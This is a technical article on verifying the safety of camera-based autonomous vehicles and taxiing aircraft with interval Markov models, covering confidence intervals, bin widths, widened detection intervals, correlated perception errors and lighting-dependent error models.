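An interval MDP built from data gives a statement with two separate probabilities. Peper and colleagues write it as one probability inside another. In terms of failure, with F for the computed upper bound, it reads

P over datasets [ P over runs (failure) ≤ F ] ≥ 1 − ε

The inner probability is how often the vehicle's runs would end in failure, and the outer one is how often a dataset collected this way would produce a valid bound. In one of their studies, an agent must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. From one corner of the area, the computed success probability is at least 0.69 at a nominal confidence level of 95%. The 95% refers to how often such bounds are valid, so it is not the agent's chance of being safe and should not be multiplied by 0.69 to get its chance of success.

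In an approval decision, the outer probability limits the chance of approving an unsafe system. If a regulator approves a system only when F is below 1%, a system whose true failure probability is above 1% will pass a single test with probability at most ε. If the developer may collect new data and retry until the system passes, the risk grows. With ε = 0.05, an unsafe system could pass at least once in ten attempts with probability up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

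Higher confidence widens the intervals and so loosens the bound on failure, but this is often worthwhile. For an error that never occurred in the test data, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only doubles the upper limit on its probability.

A valid bound may still be far from the true probability. In another experiment with the waypoint system, the computed range for the probability of success was 0.58 to 1.00, but the agent succeeded in all 4,000 simulated runs under the same conditions. The gap comes partly from the wide intervals and partly from the coarse division of space into bins. Someone who saw only the lower bound could reject a system that almost never fails.

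### How missing outcomes break the guarantee

Leaving an outcome out of the model is equivalent to giving it the probability interval [0, 0]. If the outcome can occur, its true probability lies outside that interval, so the true system is outside the set of systems that the model checker analyzes, whatever the confidence level of the other intervals.

The omission affects more than FACT's taxiing results. The interval algorithm of Peper and colleagues loops only over estimates that appeared in the data for each state. Their mountain-car study collected 100 images per state. An error with a true rate of 1% has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent images. A car that faced this 1% error rate at each of 200 steps would have an 87% chance of encountering the error at least once. Peper and colleagues found that their models covered all the simulated runs they checked, so frequent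 omissions are unlikely to matter in their examples, but this is weak evidence about rare ones.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) points out that rare outcomes are a main reason for using intervals. More data narrows the interval for an unseen outcome, but its width never reaches zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Clopper-Pearson interval cannot prove a transition impossible, however many samples there are.

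Keeping the zero cells produces intervals such as 0 to 0.0018, which Cleaveland and colleagues do not allow. They require every interval either to start above zero or to be exactly zero, because their model-checking algorithms need a fixed set of possible transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes replacing the zero lower bound with a very small positive number when the analyst knows which transitions exist. For TaxiNet, an analyst could treat every confusion as possible and use a lower bound of one in a billion, which would have almost no effect on the result. A state with no data at all needs the full interval from 0 to 1 for each outcome.

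To remove an outcome safely, an analyst has to show that it cannot happen. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest analysing the network itself to prove that certain confusions are impossible. Such a proof would have to cover every image the camera could take from the relevant positions, which is the problem the error model was meant to avoid.

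## Coarse state bins and emergency braking

The Clopper-Pearson interval for a bin covers the average error rate over the images taken in that bin, but the vehicle may spend its time in the part of the bin where the network does worst. TaxiNet's centre bin, for example, extends 1.6 metres to each side of the line, and the network puts 14.8% of the images from this bin in the next bin to the right. An aircraft that stays 1.5 metres right of the line is only 0.1 metres from the boundary. If the network errs to the right about as often as to the left, nearly half of its estimates there will fall in the wrong bin. Taking more images would only narrow the interval around 14.8%.

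Cleaveland and colleagues widen each interval to cover this variation. They prove that the resulting interval MDP is conservative if the widening is large enough. Their case study is a car that has to brake for an obstacle.

### The braking car

The car approaches a stationary obstacle and must never come within 5 metres of it. With d for the distance, v for the speed, b for the braking command and τ for the time step, the car moves as follows:

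d′ = d − τv

v′ = v − τb

The vision network only reports whether it sees the obstacle. When it does, the controller calculates two numbers. One is the time to collision, d/v. The other is a warning index, which compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop:

WI = (d − v²/2a) / 2v

Here a is the maximum deceleration, and the 2 in the denominator is a typical driver's reaction time in seconds. The car brakes fully if both numbers are at or below their thresholds, lightly if only one is, and not at all if neither is. If the network misses the obstacle, the car does not brake during that step, even if it was braking a moment earlier.

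In the tests, the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second. To stop within the available 45 metres, it needs an average deceleration of 20²/(2 × 45) = 4.4 metres per second squared. If it never brakes, it covers the 45 metres in 2.25 seconds.

The error model for this car needs only one number at each distance, the probability that the network detects the obstacle. For their first experiments, the team replaced the network with a synthetic detector whose detection probability at distance x they knew exactly:

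p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1(x − 35)))

This detector sees the obstacle 95% of the time at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres.

### From a bin's average to its range

In the bin from 30 to 40 metres, the average detection probability is 0.5, but the actual probability falls from 0.622 at the near end to 0.378 at the far end. If an analyst has 1,000 images spread evenly over the bin and the detector succeeds in half of them, the 95% interval is 0.469 to 0.531.

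Suppose the car takes five images between 40 and 38 metres and must detect the obstacle in at least one of them to stop in time. The detector misses all five with probability 0.599⁵ ≈ 0.077. Under the interval, this probability is at most 0.531⁵ ≈ 0.042. The interval is correct for the bin as a whole, but these five images all come from the end of the bin where the detector misses most often.

The method deals with this in three steps:

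1. Divide the range of states into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, with the union-bound correction for the number of bins.
3. Widen each interval by an estimate of how much the detection probability varies within the bin.

For the third step, the team fits a single logistic curve, LR(x), to the whole dataset. This is an S-shaped curve of the same family as p(x), which gives an estimated detection probability at every distance. The widening for bin s is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin:

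δ_s = max LR(x) − min LR(x), over all x in s

If the interval from the second step runs from l to u, the final interval runs from l − δ_s to u + δ_s, cut off at 0 and 1.

The interval widens by the full δ_s on each side because the images may not be spread evenly across the bin. If most of them come from the near end, their average is close to the bin's highest detection probability, and the lowest may be almost δ_s below that average. For the bin from 30 to 40 metres, δ_s is 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.245 (from unrounded values), and the widened interval, 0.224 to 0.776, covers every detection probability in the bin.

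The team also tried using the fitted curve itself as the error model, along with the fit's confidence interval. That interval measures uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best. If the real detector does not follow a logistic curve, a large dataset produces a narrow interval around the wrong probabilities.

### Binning the controller and the dynamics

Distance and speed are continuous, so the model of the car's motion also needs bins. A conservative model includes a transition from each bin to every bin that any of its states can reach. Keeping only one transition per bin would be unsafe, because states in the same bin can lead to different bins.

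This example uses a time step of 0.1 seconds and full braking of 8 metres per second squared, both chosen for illustration. If the distance is 40 to 41 metres and the speed is 15 to 16 metres per second, then one step later the distance is 38.4 to 39.5 metres and the speed is 14.2 to 15.2 metres per second. With bins of 1 metre and 1 metre per second, the car could now be in any of four bins. Their probabilities depend on where in the original bin the car was, which the model does not record. The model therefore treats the four bins as choices in an MDP.

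The controller's thresholds create more choices. In the same starting bin, the time to collision ranges from 40/16 = 2.5 seconds to 41/15 = 2.73 seconds. If the threshold is 2.6 seconds, some states in the bin are below it and others above, so the model must allow both braking commands. The error model's bins can also have different boundaries from the motion bins. If a motion bin overlaps two of the error model's bins, the model allows either detection interval.

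Bins that are too wide can make this part of the model useless. In the example, one step of full braking lowers the speed by 0.8 metres per second, which is less than the width of a speed bin. A car travelling at 15.9 metres per second slows to 15.1 and stays in the same bin. The model records only the bin, not the car's exact speed within it, so the worst-case choice can keep the car in that bin at every later step, and the modelled car brakes without ever slowing down. With speed bins 0.4 metres per second wide, every step of full braking lowers the speed by two bins.

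### The guarantee and its premise

Let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest safety probabilities that the model checker finds for the combined model. By the theorem, the real system's safety probability lies between them. The proof starts with the Clopper-Pearson intervals, which all contain their bins' averages with the chosen confidence. When they do, the widened intervals contain every detection probability within each bin. The conservative motion model also includes everything the real car can do, so the real system is one of the systems that the model checker covers.

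The first of these facts holds only at a chosen confidence level, so the conclusion does too. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) state in the abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*, that the models are conservative "with a user-specified probability".

To establish the second fact, Cleaveland and colleagues assume without proof that, in every bin, the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true detection probability. They explain that in practice this means some logistic curve matches the true probabilities. They report that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical investigation to future work.

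A logistic curve in one variable either rises throughout or falls throughout, so it can't represent a local weakness. Suppose a detector succeeds 90% of the time at every distance except between 20 and 22 metres, where glare cuts this to 30%. The fitted curve would be almost flat and would therefore widen the interval very little. In a bin from 15 to 25 metres, the average would be 0.78, and 1,000 images would give an interval of about 0.75 to 0.81. The true probability in the glare is far below this, and more data would only narrow the wrong interval. A separate bin from 20 to 22 metres would reveal the problem regardless of the fitted curve, so narrow bins make the guarantee less dependent on the premise that the curve is accurate.

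The premise can also fail slightly when the detector is logistic, because the analyst estimates the slope of the curve from data and the estimate will often be too shallow by chance. This is less serious because the widening usually has some slack. If the images are spread evenly over a bin, the lowest probability is only about half the bin's variation below the average, while the method subtracts the full variation.

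A weaker assumption, that detection never improves with distance, would work almost as well for this car. It implies that the lowest detection probability in one bin is at least the average in the next bin out. For the synthetic detector, the average between 40 and 50 metres is 0.273, so that is a valid lower limit for the bin from 30 to 40 metres. The logistic widening gives 0.255 before sampling error. The neighbouring-bin limit does not require the true curve to have any particular shape beyond that assumption, although a patch of glare would invalidate it too.

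### Choosing the bin width

Wide bins contain more images, which reduces sampling error, but the detection probability varies more within them. The table shows both effects for bins centred on 35 metres, where the synthetic detector's probability changes fastest. The 95% interval for each bin is calculated assuming 100 images per metre, with successful detections in half of them.

| Bin width (m) | Images | Sampling margin | Widening | Total margin |
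| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.145 | 0.012 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.124 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.276 |

The 10-metre bin has less than a third of the 1-metre bin's sampling error, but its total margin is more than twice as large. For a bin of width w, with m images per metre and a curve that changes by s per metre, the total margin is roughly

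s·w + 0.98/√(m·w)

The margin is smallest at a bin width of w = (0.49/(s√m))^(2/3), which is 1.6 metres for s = 0.025 and m = 100. At this width, the margin is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of images, so halving it takes eight times as many images, compared with four times for halving sampling error alone.

Narrower bins also mean that more intervals must all hold. Covering 5 to 50 metres takes 45 bins of 1 metre, and correcting for 45 intervals raises the sampling margin from 0.10 to about 0.16. With five 10-metre bins, the margin rises only from 0.03 to 0.04. The best width also depends on the distance. Between 5 and 15 metres, the synthetic detector's probability changes by only 0.07, so wide bins introduce much less error there than around 35 metres.

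Cleaveland and colleagues also considered bins that each contain the same number of images, which are narrow where data are plentiful and wide where they are scarce. This equalises the sampling error, but the bin widths do not depend on how steep the curve is. They found that how they placed the boundaries made little or no difference to their results.

### The test in a driving simulator

The team then tested the method with a real detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector was an image-classification version of YOLO11, a widely used family of image-recognition networks, and the obstacle was a red Toyota Prius.

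The error model is based on 500 drives towards the obstacle, each at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away. These gave 181,000 data points, or 362 per run. If the points were evenly spaced, there were about 860 for each metre of distance. At that density, and with a curve as steep as the synthetic one, the best bin width at around 35 metres from the obstacle would be just under a metre.

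The true safety probability was estimated from another 500 runs of the complete braking system, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the 95% interval for the probability of safety is about 0.30 to 0.38.

The team compared several ways of obtaining the detection probabilities across a range of bin widths. A result counts as valid here if the computed safety range contains the measured probability.

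| Source of detection probabilities | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One value per bin | Similar to unwidened intervals, with narrower ranges | Never valid |
| Intervals without widening | Valid only for very small bins | Valid only for small bins |
| Confidence interval of the logistic fit | Almost the same as using the true probabilities | Not valid for small bins |
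| Widened intervals | Valid at every width | Valid at every width |

Even with one value per bin, the result is a range of safety probabilities because of the choices in the motion model. Without widening, the intervals fail at larger bin widths for the reason the method was designed to address. The logistic fit did well on the synthetic detector because that detector is exactly logistic. It failed in CARLA, which suggests that YOLO11's detection curve isn't logistic, although the widening step relies on the same kind of fit. About three-quarters of the data points used in this fit probably came from more than 50 metres away, where the braking car never went.

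Sampling error is unlikely to explain why single values failed at every bin width. A 5-metre bin would contain about 4,300 data points, which would give a sampling margin of about 0.015 if they were independent, and chance errors in different bins partly cancel. The detection probability also varies little within small bins, so something else was probably wrong with the model. Neighbouring frames from one run may share the same mistake, or the detector may behave differently in a car braking from 20 metres per second than in one driving steadily at 6. The widened intervals may have been valid partly because they were wide enough to absorb errors that the theorem does not cover.

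### How useful the valid intervals are

A safety range of 0 to 1 would pass all of these tests, so the width of the ranges matters as much as their validity. Cleaveland and colleagues call their bounds "quite conservative for larger bin widths" and leave reducing this conservatism to future work. Co-author Ivan Ruchkin's research group, the TEA Lab, wrote in its report on the conference talk that "the rumor is that these abstractions are too conservative".

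A simplified example shows how quickly the margins add up. A car drives at a constant 20 metres per second and takes ten images a second, at 49, 47, 45 metres and so on down to 31. It keeps braking after the first detection, so it stops safely if the synthetic detector detects the obstacle in at least one of the ten images. The true probability of failure is 0.0060. The table gives the range of failure probabilities that widened intervals allow, with 95% confidence for each bin and images that match the true probabilities. For the 1-metre bins, each image falls in the middle of its own bin.

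| Bin width | Images per bin | Lowest failure probability | Highest failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.036 |
| 1 m | Unlimited | 0.0040 | 0.0087 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.22 |
| 10 m | Unlimited | 0.00005 | 0.15 |

With 10-metre bins, even unlimited data could not establish that this car is more than about 85% safe, although it is 99.4% safe. With 1-metre bins, more data helps a great deal. Using the exact average for each 10-metre bin would give a failure probability of 0.0064, very close to the true value, because the car crosses each bin at a steady speed. The range of possible failure probabilities is wide mostly because it must also cover cars that spend their critical moments at the worst end of a bin.

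The CARLA car crashed in two-thirds of its runs, so even a loose upper bound on its safety might be enough to reject it. But to approve a good car, an analyst needs a lower bound close to 1. For this braking system, that bound depends mainly on the lower ends of the detection intervals, because missed obstacles cause collisions. A single bin with few images or a steep detection curve can lower the bound if the car must pass through it at a critical moment.

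Widening the intervals by less gives tighter bounds. In the synthetic study, the team multiplied δ_s by 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and the safety range still contained the true probability at 0.7. This is plausible because half the variation would be enough for a bin with evenly spread images and a nearly straight curve. The team presents the factor as a way for users to express how much risk they accept, but the proof covers only the full widening, a factor of 1. The team knew 0.7 was enough because they could check the result against the true safety probability. An analyst with a real car would need closed-loop test runs to do the same.

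With enough such runs, the analyst could estimate the safety probability directly. The 500 braking runs in CARLA gave an interval 0.08 wide. At every bin width, the range from the full method contained that interval, so the model was never more precise than the direct test. However, the direct result applies only to one controller starting at 50 metres and 20 metres per second. If detection depends only on distance, the analyst can reuse the 181,000 data points for other starting speeds or a redesigned controller without doing more braking runs.

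## Errors that persist: lighting, repeated frames and changing conditions

A confusion matrix records how often the network errs in each state, but not whether those errors are isolated or occur in long runs. A Markov chain built from it draws a new estimate at every control step, independently of earlier estimates given the current state. But consecutive camera images are taken moments apart, in the same light and from almost the same place, so whatever caused an error in one image is often still present in the next.

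### One miss rate, several crash rates

Suppose that a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in five images in a row, and that the detector misses the obstacle in one image out of ten. The probability of a crash over five images depends on how the misses cluster:

| How the misses occur | Probability of five misses in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Independently in each image | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |
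| A fifth of runs miss half the time, the rest never | 0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.00625 |
| Misses last for the whole run | 0.1 |

All three cases produce the same confusion matrix, yet the highest probability is 10,000 times the lowest. Taking more test images would not reveal which case applies unless the analyst also recorded which images came from the same run.

Clustering can also make a system safer. If a single miss in the five images causes a crash, the crash probability is 0.41 with independent misses, 0.19 if a fifth of runs miss half the time, and 0.1 if misses last for the whole run. In the pedestrian model, the car with no spare braking distance did better with persistent labels for this reason. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the risk when a system cannot tolerate isolated errors, and to understate it otherwise.

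Many safety measures, such as the taxiing system's run-time guard, work by tolerating isolated errors. The system aborts after the guard rejects ten photographs in a row. The guard's rejection rate is 0.179, so if the photographs are independent, the probability of ten straight rejections is about 3 in 100 million. If each rejection makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.179 × 0.9⁹ = 0.07, about two million times higher. If the cause of the first rejection stays in view for all ten photographs, the probability is 0.179, and the system aborts at nearly one control step in five.

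### Repeated frames and the effective sample size

Persistent errors also make the Clopper-Pearson intervals too narrow. If the network tends to get neighbouring frames right or wrong together, a thousand frames contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give the same precision. For n images that come in runs of m images each, it is

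n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two images from the same run. If ρ = 0, every image counts in full. If ρ = 1, all the images in a run are right or wrong together, and each run counts as one image.

The emergency-braking data show how large the difference can be. For *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) collected 180,500 data points in the CARLA driving simulator from only 500 approaches to the obstacle, each starting 200 metres away. Each approach therefore supplied 361 images, or about 18 for every 10 metres. A 10-metre bin would contain about 9,000 images from 500 runs. The table shows how much information these images provide for several illustrative values of ρ if the detector succeeds half the time.

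| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Correct 95% margin | True confidence level of the usual "95%" interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,000 | 0.010 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 3,333 | 0.017 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 947 | 0.032 | 48% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.044 | 36% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true rate less than half the time. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% with the same data would increase this to only about 71%.

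A simple way to restore the guarantee is to pick one image at random from each run in each bin. This leaves 500 images that are independent if the runs are, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies to them. The margin grows from 0.010 to 0.044. The team would need more runs to narrow it, because a faster camera only adds frames to the same runs.

The TaxiNet data probably have the same weakness. In the earlier analysis of a similar Boeing network, 558 images with large heading errors formed only 30 unbroken sequences. If each sequence is one independent event, the relative uncertainty in the error rate is at least 18% (1/√30), compared with about 4% (1/√558) if all 558 errors were independent.

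When images are not independent, the upper limits on the rates of errors that never occurred in testing are also less reliable. The limit of 0.0018 for TaxiNet classifying a left-pointing heading as "pointing right" assumes 2,101 independent images. If those images provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, the limit rises to 0.018.

Separate runs can also share a cause of error. If a team records all its runs on one sunny afternoon, it has sampled the weather only once.

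### Separate error models for bright and dark

Lighting is an obvious cause of persistent errors, and an analyst can label images by it. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's taxiing images into bright and dark groups and built an error model for each. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The overall figure is 70.0%, which implies that about 43% of the images are bright. That figure doesn't describe the network's performance in either kind of light.

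The type of error changes as well as the rate. The following figures are for images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, and the network got the position right.

| Estimated heading | Bright images | Dark images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing left | 44 (4.2%) | 621 (54.8%) |
| Straight | 964 (92.9%) | 499 (44.0%) |
| Pointing right | 30 (2.9%) | 14 (1.2%) |

In the dark, the network is more likely to estimate "pointing left" than to give the correct answer. This error starts the most common route to failure in the original taxiing model, which assigned it a probability of about 0.3 at every step. When the data are divided by lighting, the error is rare in bright light, but in the dark it occurs at more than half of an aircraft's steps on the line.

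Watson and colleagues computed failure probabilities over two periods of 20 steps each to see how this affects safety. The aircraft starts at the centre with a straight heading nine times in ten, and in the worst possible state otherwise. The "pooled" row is the earlier result, with bright and dark images mixed at random at every step.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case failure probability |
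| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled result is ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light and little more than half the correct figure for one that stays in the dark. It is less misleading as an average over many runs. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be 0.33. An operator who knows the weather would still make a bad decision with the pooled figure, because it is too high to justify taxiing in bright light and understates the danger in the dark.

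Most of the bright-light risk comes from allowing for a bad start. The probability that the aircraft fails within two bright periods is 0.009 if it starts at the centre with a straight heading, and 0.221 if it starts in the worst state, at the far right and pointing right. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an overall failure probability of 0.030.

The same allowance explains why starting in the dark is worse than ending in it. An aircraft that starts in the worst state fails within a single dark period with probability 0.829. If it starts in bright light instead, the controller usually brings it back towards the line before the dark period begins.

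### Scenario summaries

A taxiing run may pass through many periods of light and shade. Building a new Markov chain for every possible sequence would be slow, so Watson and colleagues compute a summary of each period once and combine the summaries.

A scenario is an environment condition together with a number of steps, such as "dark for 20 steps". Its summary is a pair (A, b). The matrix A gives the probability of starting in one working state and ending the scenario in another. The vector b gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities for one step, and H is the number of steps, both parts can be read from P raised to the power H:

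P^H = [ A b ; 0 1 ]

The bottom row means that a failed aircraft stays failed. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the failure probability is x·b.

Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second from whatever state it has reached. The combined failure vector is the sum of the probabilities of these two outcomes.

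The paper illustrates summaries with a system that has two working states:

A = [ 0.6 0.2 ; 0.2 0.7 ], b = [ 0.2 ; 0.1 ]

Running this scenario twice from state 1 gives a failure probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. From state 2 it is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

The same vector also determines which starts are acceptable for a given limit on the failure probability. They are exactly those for which x·b does not exceed the limit.

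Computing the bright and dark summaries for the taxiing system took about 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them afterwards takes almost no time. PRISM alone took 7 seconds to compute the failure vector for two bright periods and 482 seconds for 64. The advantage of using summaries grows with the number of sequences, because every sequence uses the same two.

### A bound for any order of conditions

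Summaries give exact results for a known sequence of scenarios, but nobody knows in advance when clouds will arrive. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that bounds the failure probability for any sequence of k scenarios from a fixed list.

The rule needs a condition φ on the starting probabilities, such as "the probability of being in state 1 is at most 0.7". For every scenario on the list, the analyst has to show two things:

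- If φ holds at the start, the scenario causes failure with probability at most ε.
- If φ holds at the start, it also holds at the end for the runs that have not failed.

The surviving runs then begin the next scenario under the same condition, so at least a fraction 1 − ε of them survives each time. After k scenarios, the failure probability is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

This does not assume that errors are independent across periods. The second requirement allows the surviving aircraft to be in worse positions than at the start, as long as φ still holds.

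In the two-state example, φ says that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The failure probability is 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is highest when x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17

Watson and colleagues give ε as 0.15 in both the preprint and the conference version, but the correct value is 0.17. The survivors satisfy φ again, so the rule works with the corrected value. Starting from x₁ = 0.7, the actual failure probability after five scenarios is 0.568. The bound is 0.606 with ε = 0.17, but with ε = 0.15 it is 0.556, which is below the actual probability. The mistake is only in the illustration and does not affect the proof of the rule.

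To find a suitable φ for a real system, the team picks a value of ε and lets φ be the set of starting states from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε. The Z3 solver then checks whether the survivors always remain in φ. If they do not, the team tries a higher ε.

For the taxiing system in bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, so the failure probability over k bright periods is at most 1 − 0.99^k. For two periods the bound is 0.020, compared with an exact probability of 0.009 when starting from the centre with a straight heading. Over 64 periods, or 1,280 steps, the bound reaches 0.47.

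If any period may be bright or dark, the team's value of ε is 0.306, and the bound is 0.52 after two periods and 0.84 after five. The bound applies to an aircraft that starts at the centre with a straight heading, whose failure probability in one dark period is 0.301. The near-nominal start in the earlier table includes a one-in-ten chance of the worst state, which raises the one-period failure probability to about 0.35. The bound therefore does not cover that start, and the figure of 0.551 for two dark periods can exceed 0.52.

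Under the rule, the light can change only between periods. The analysis therefore does not cover an aircraft that passes in and out of a building's shadow within 20 steps, unless the team defines shorter scenarios. Shortening the scenarios increases their number, and k in the bound grows accordingly.

### Track segments as conditions

Watson and colleagues treat the shape of the track as the environment condition in their other case study. A simulated car from F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous race cars, drives through left turns, right turns and straights. Its laser scanner returns 21 distances, and a small neural network uses these to estimate the car's position and heading. The car fails if it leaves the track or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment.

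The team trained the network on 1,000 simulated scans for every state in each kind of segment, and counted its errors on a second set of the same size. The table gives worst-case failure probabilities for a car that starts near the middle of the track, facing forwards, with the same one-in-ten allowance.

| Segments | Failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| Four straights | 0.00 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 |
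| Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

The car is much safer on a clockwise loop than on an anticlockwise one, but a single left turn after a right turn and two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row. The sequence ending in a right turn shows that the earlier segments contribute little failure themselves, so they probably leave the car badly placed for a left turn. Starting position does affect the risk, since the probability of failure over four left turns rises from 0.338 to 0.804 if the car is likely to start on the right side of the track. The matrix A includes this effect, which a separate failure rate for each kind of segment would omit.

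The bounds for arbitrary tracks vary widely in usefulness. For straights alone, ε = 0, so the model car never fails, however many there are. If the track may contain right turns and straights, ε = 0.13 and the bound over four segments is 0.43, compared with exact results of 0.069 and 0.060 for the two such sequences in the table. If left turns may also occur, ε = 0.74 and the bound is 0.93 after two segments.

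The study makes the task easier by giving the controller the type of segment the car is in, and it models the car's motion on a simple grid. Watson and colleagues say the computed probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" and recommend using them to spot trends.

### Persistence within one condition

Dividing the images by lighting accounts only for errors that persist because of lighting. Within the dark scenario, the chain still draws a new estimate at every step. Watson and colleagues explicitly assume that the condition and the discrete state together determine the distribution of estimates.

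Grouping images by brightness can hide errors that persist from frame to frame. The aircraft's own shadow caused errors in an early version of TaxiNet on clear afternoons. Those images would all belong to the bright group, where average accuracy is high. But an aircraft taxiing at three in the afternoon would have the shadow in view in frame after frame, while one taxiing at ten in the morning would never have it in view.

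One response is to give the error model memory. In the simplest version, the probability of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous image. Let p be the overall miss rate and r the probability that a miss is followed by another. A run of misses then lasts 1/(1 − r) images on average, and the probability that five given consecutive images are all misses is p·r⁴. In the next table, p is fixed at 0.1 and only r varies. The last column shows results for a majority filter, which reports the object only if the detector found it in at least two of the last three images.

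| r | Average run of misses | Five misses in a row | Miss rate after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 images | 0.00001 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 2 images | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 5 images | 0.041 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 10 images | 0.066 | 0.099 |

The filter removes almost three-quarters of misses when they are independent, but less than 4% when a run of misses lasts five images on average.

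In their 2021 braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues used such a filter and included memory in the model they checked with PRISM. They noted that successive detections are correlated because of the weather and the car's similar positions. The detection probability therefore depends on a 10-metre distance bin and the last three outcomes. With eight possible histories, each bin needs eight probabilities instead of one.

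The team compared the result with 300 simulated braking runs from 160 metres, 20 of which ended in a crash. For a range of bin sizes, the model gave a lower safety probability than the simulation, so its estimates were cautious. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the memory contributed.

Cleaveland and colleagues' 2025 method drops the history, so detection depends only on distance. Their proof of conservatism therefore covers variation within a distance bin but not runs of errors. Restoring the three-outcome history would split each bin's images among eight intervals.

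A short memory also has limits. For the detector that misses half the time in a fifth of runs and never in the rest, a model that remembers three outcomes correctly predicts a miss probability of 0.5 after three misses. But even in a bad run, the detector sometimes succeeds three times in a row. The model then predicts a miss probability of 0.015, because most sequences of three successes come from good runs, although the true probability in this run is still 0.5. Three frames can capture a brief flicker, but a cause that lasts for minutes needs its own variable in the model, such as Watson and colleagues' lighting condition.

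### Simulated driving with long and short gaps

The length of a gap in detection matters more in some driving tasks than in others. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the miss rate and the average gap length separately. They fed the resulting errors to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator.

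In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

A test with a jaywalking pedestrian gave the opposite pattern. The detector always found the pedestrian, but the tracking software sometimes treated the detection as a new object. Without a continuous track, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the car no longer braked for the pedestrian. Piazzoni and colleagues designed this test to reproduce failures behind a fatal accident with an experimental vehicle in 2018.

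Frequent short interruptions in detection can also upset the control of the car, even when the individual errors are small. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that, under these attacks, detections that came and went between frames made the braking oscillate in 52.4% of runs. The share was 61.2% when another vehicle cut in. An error model without memory would include some flicker, but the miss rate would determine how often it occurred, rather than the recorded sequence.

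### Learning the gaps from recorded driving

The 2020 tests used invented error patterns. In *PEM* (short for "perception error model"), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated error patterns from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 driving scenes in nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and compared its output with the annotated objects.

They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, and also sorted objects by how much of them was visible. Each combination has its own two-state chain. To estimate a transition probability, the team counts how often a detected object stays detected or disappears, and how often a missed one reappears:

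a(k, l) = transitions from k to l / all transitions from k

where k and l are each "detected" or "missed". This uses the same kind of fraction as a confusion matrix, but it counts pairs of successive frames. Some combinations contain few objects, so the team smooths each estimate towards those of neighbouring zones. A zone with no data takes the average of its neighbours. The smoothing gives more stable numbers, but these are single estimates without confidence intervals.

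The chain's probabilities also depend on the time between frames. The nuScenes annotations come twice a second, so the chain can't represent gaps shorter than half a second. An analyst who applied the same probabilities ten times a second would make every gap one-fifth of its proper length.

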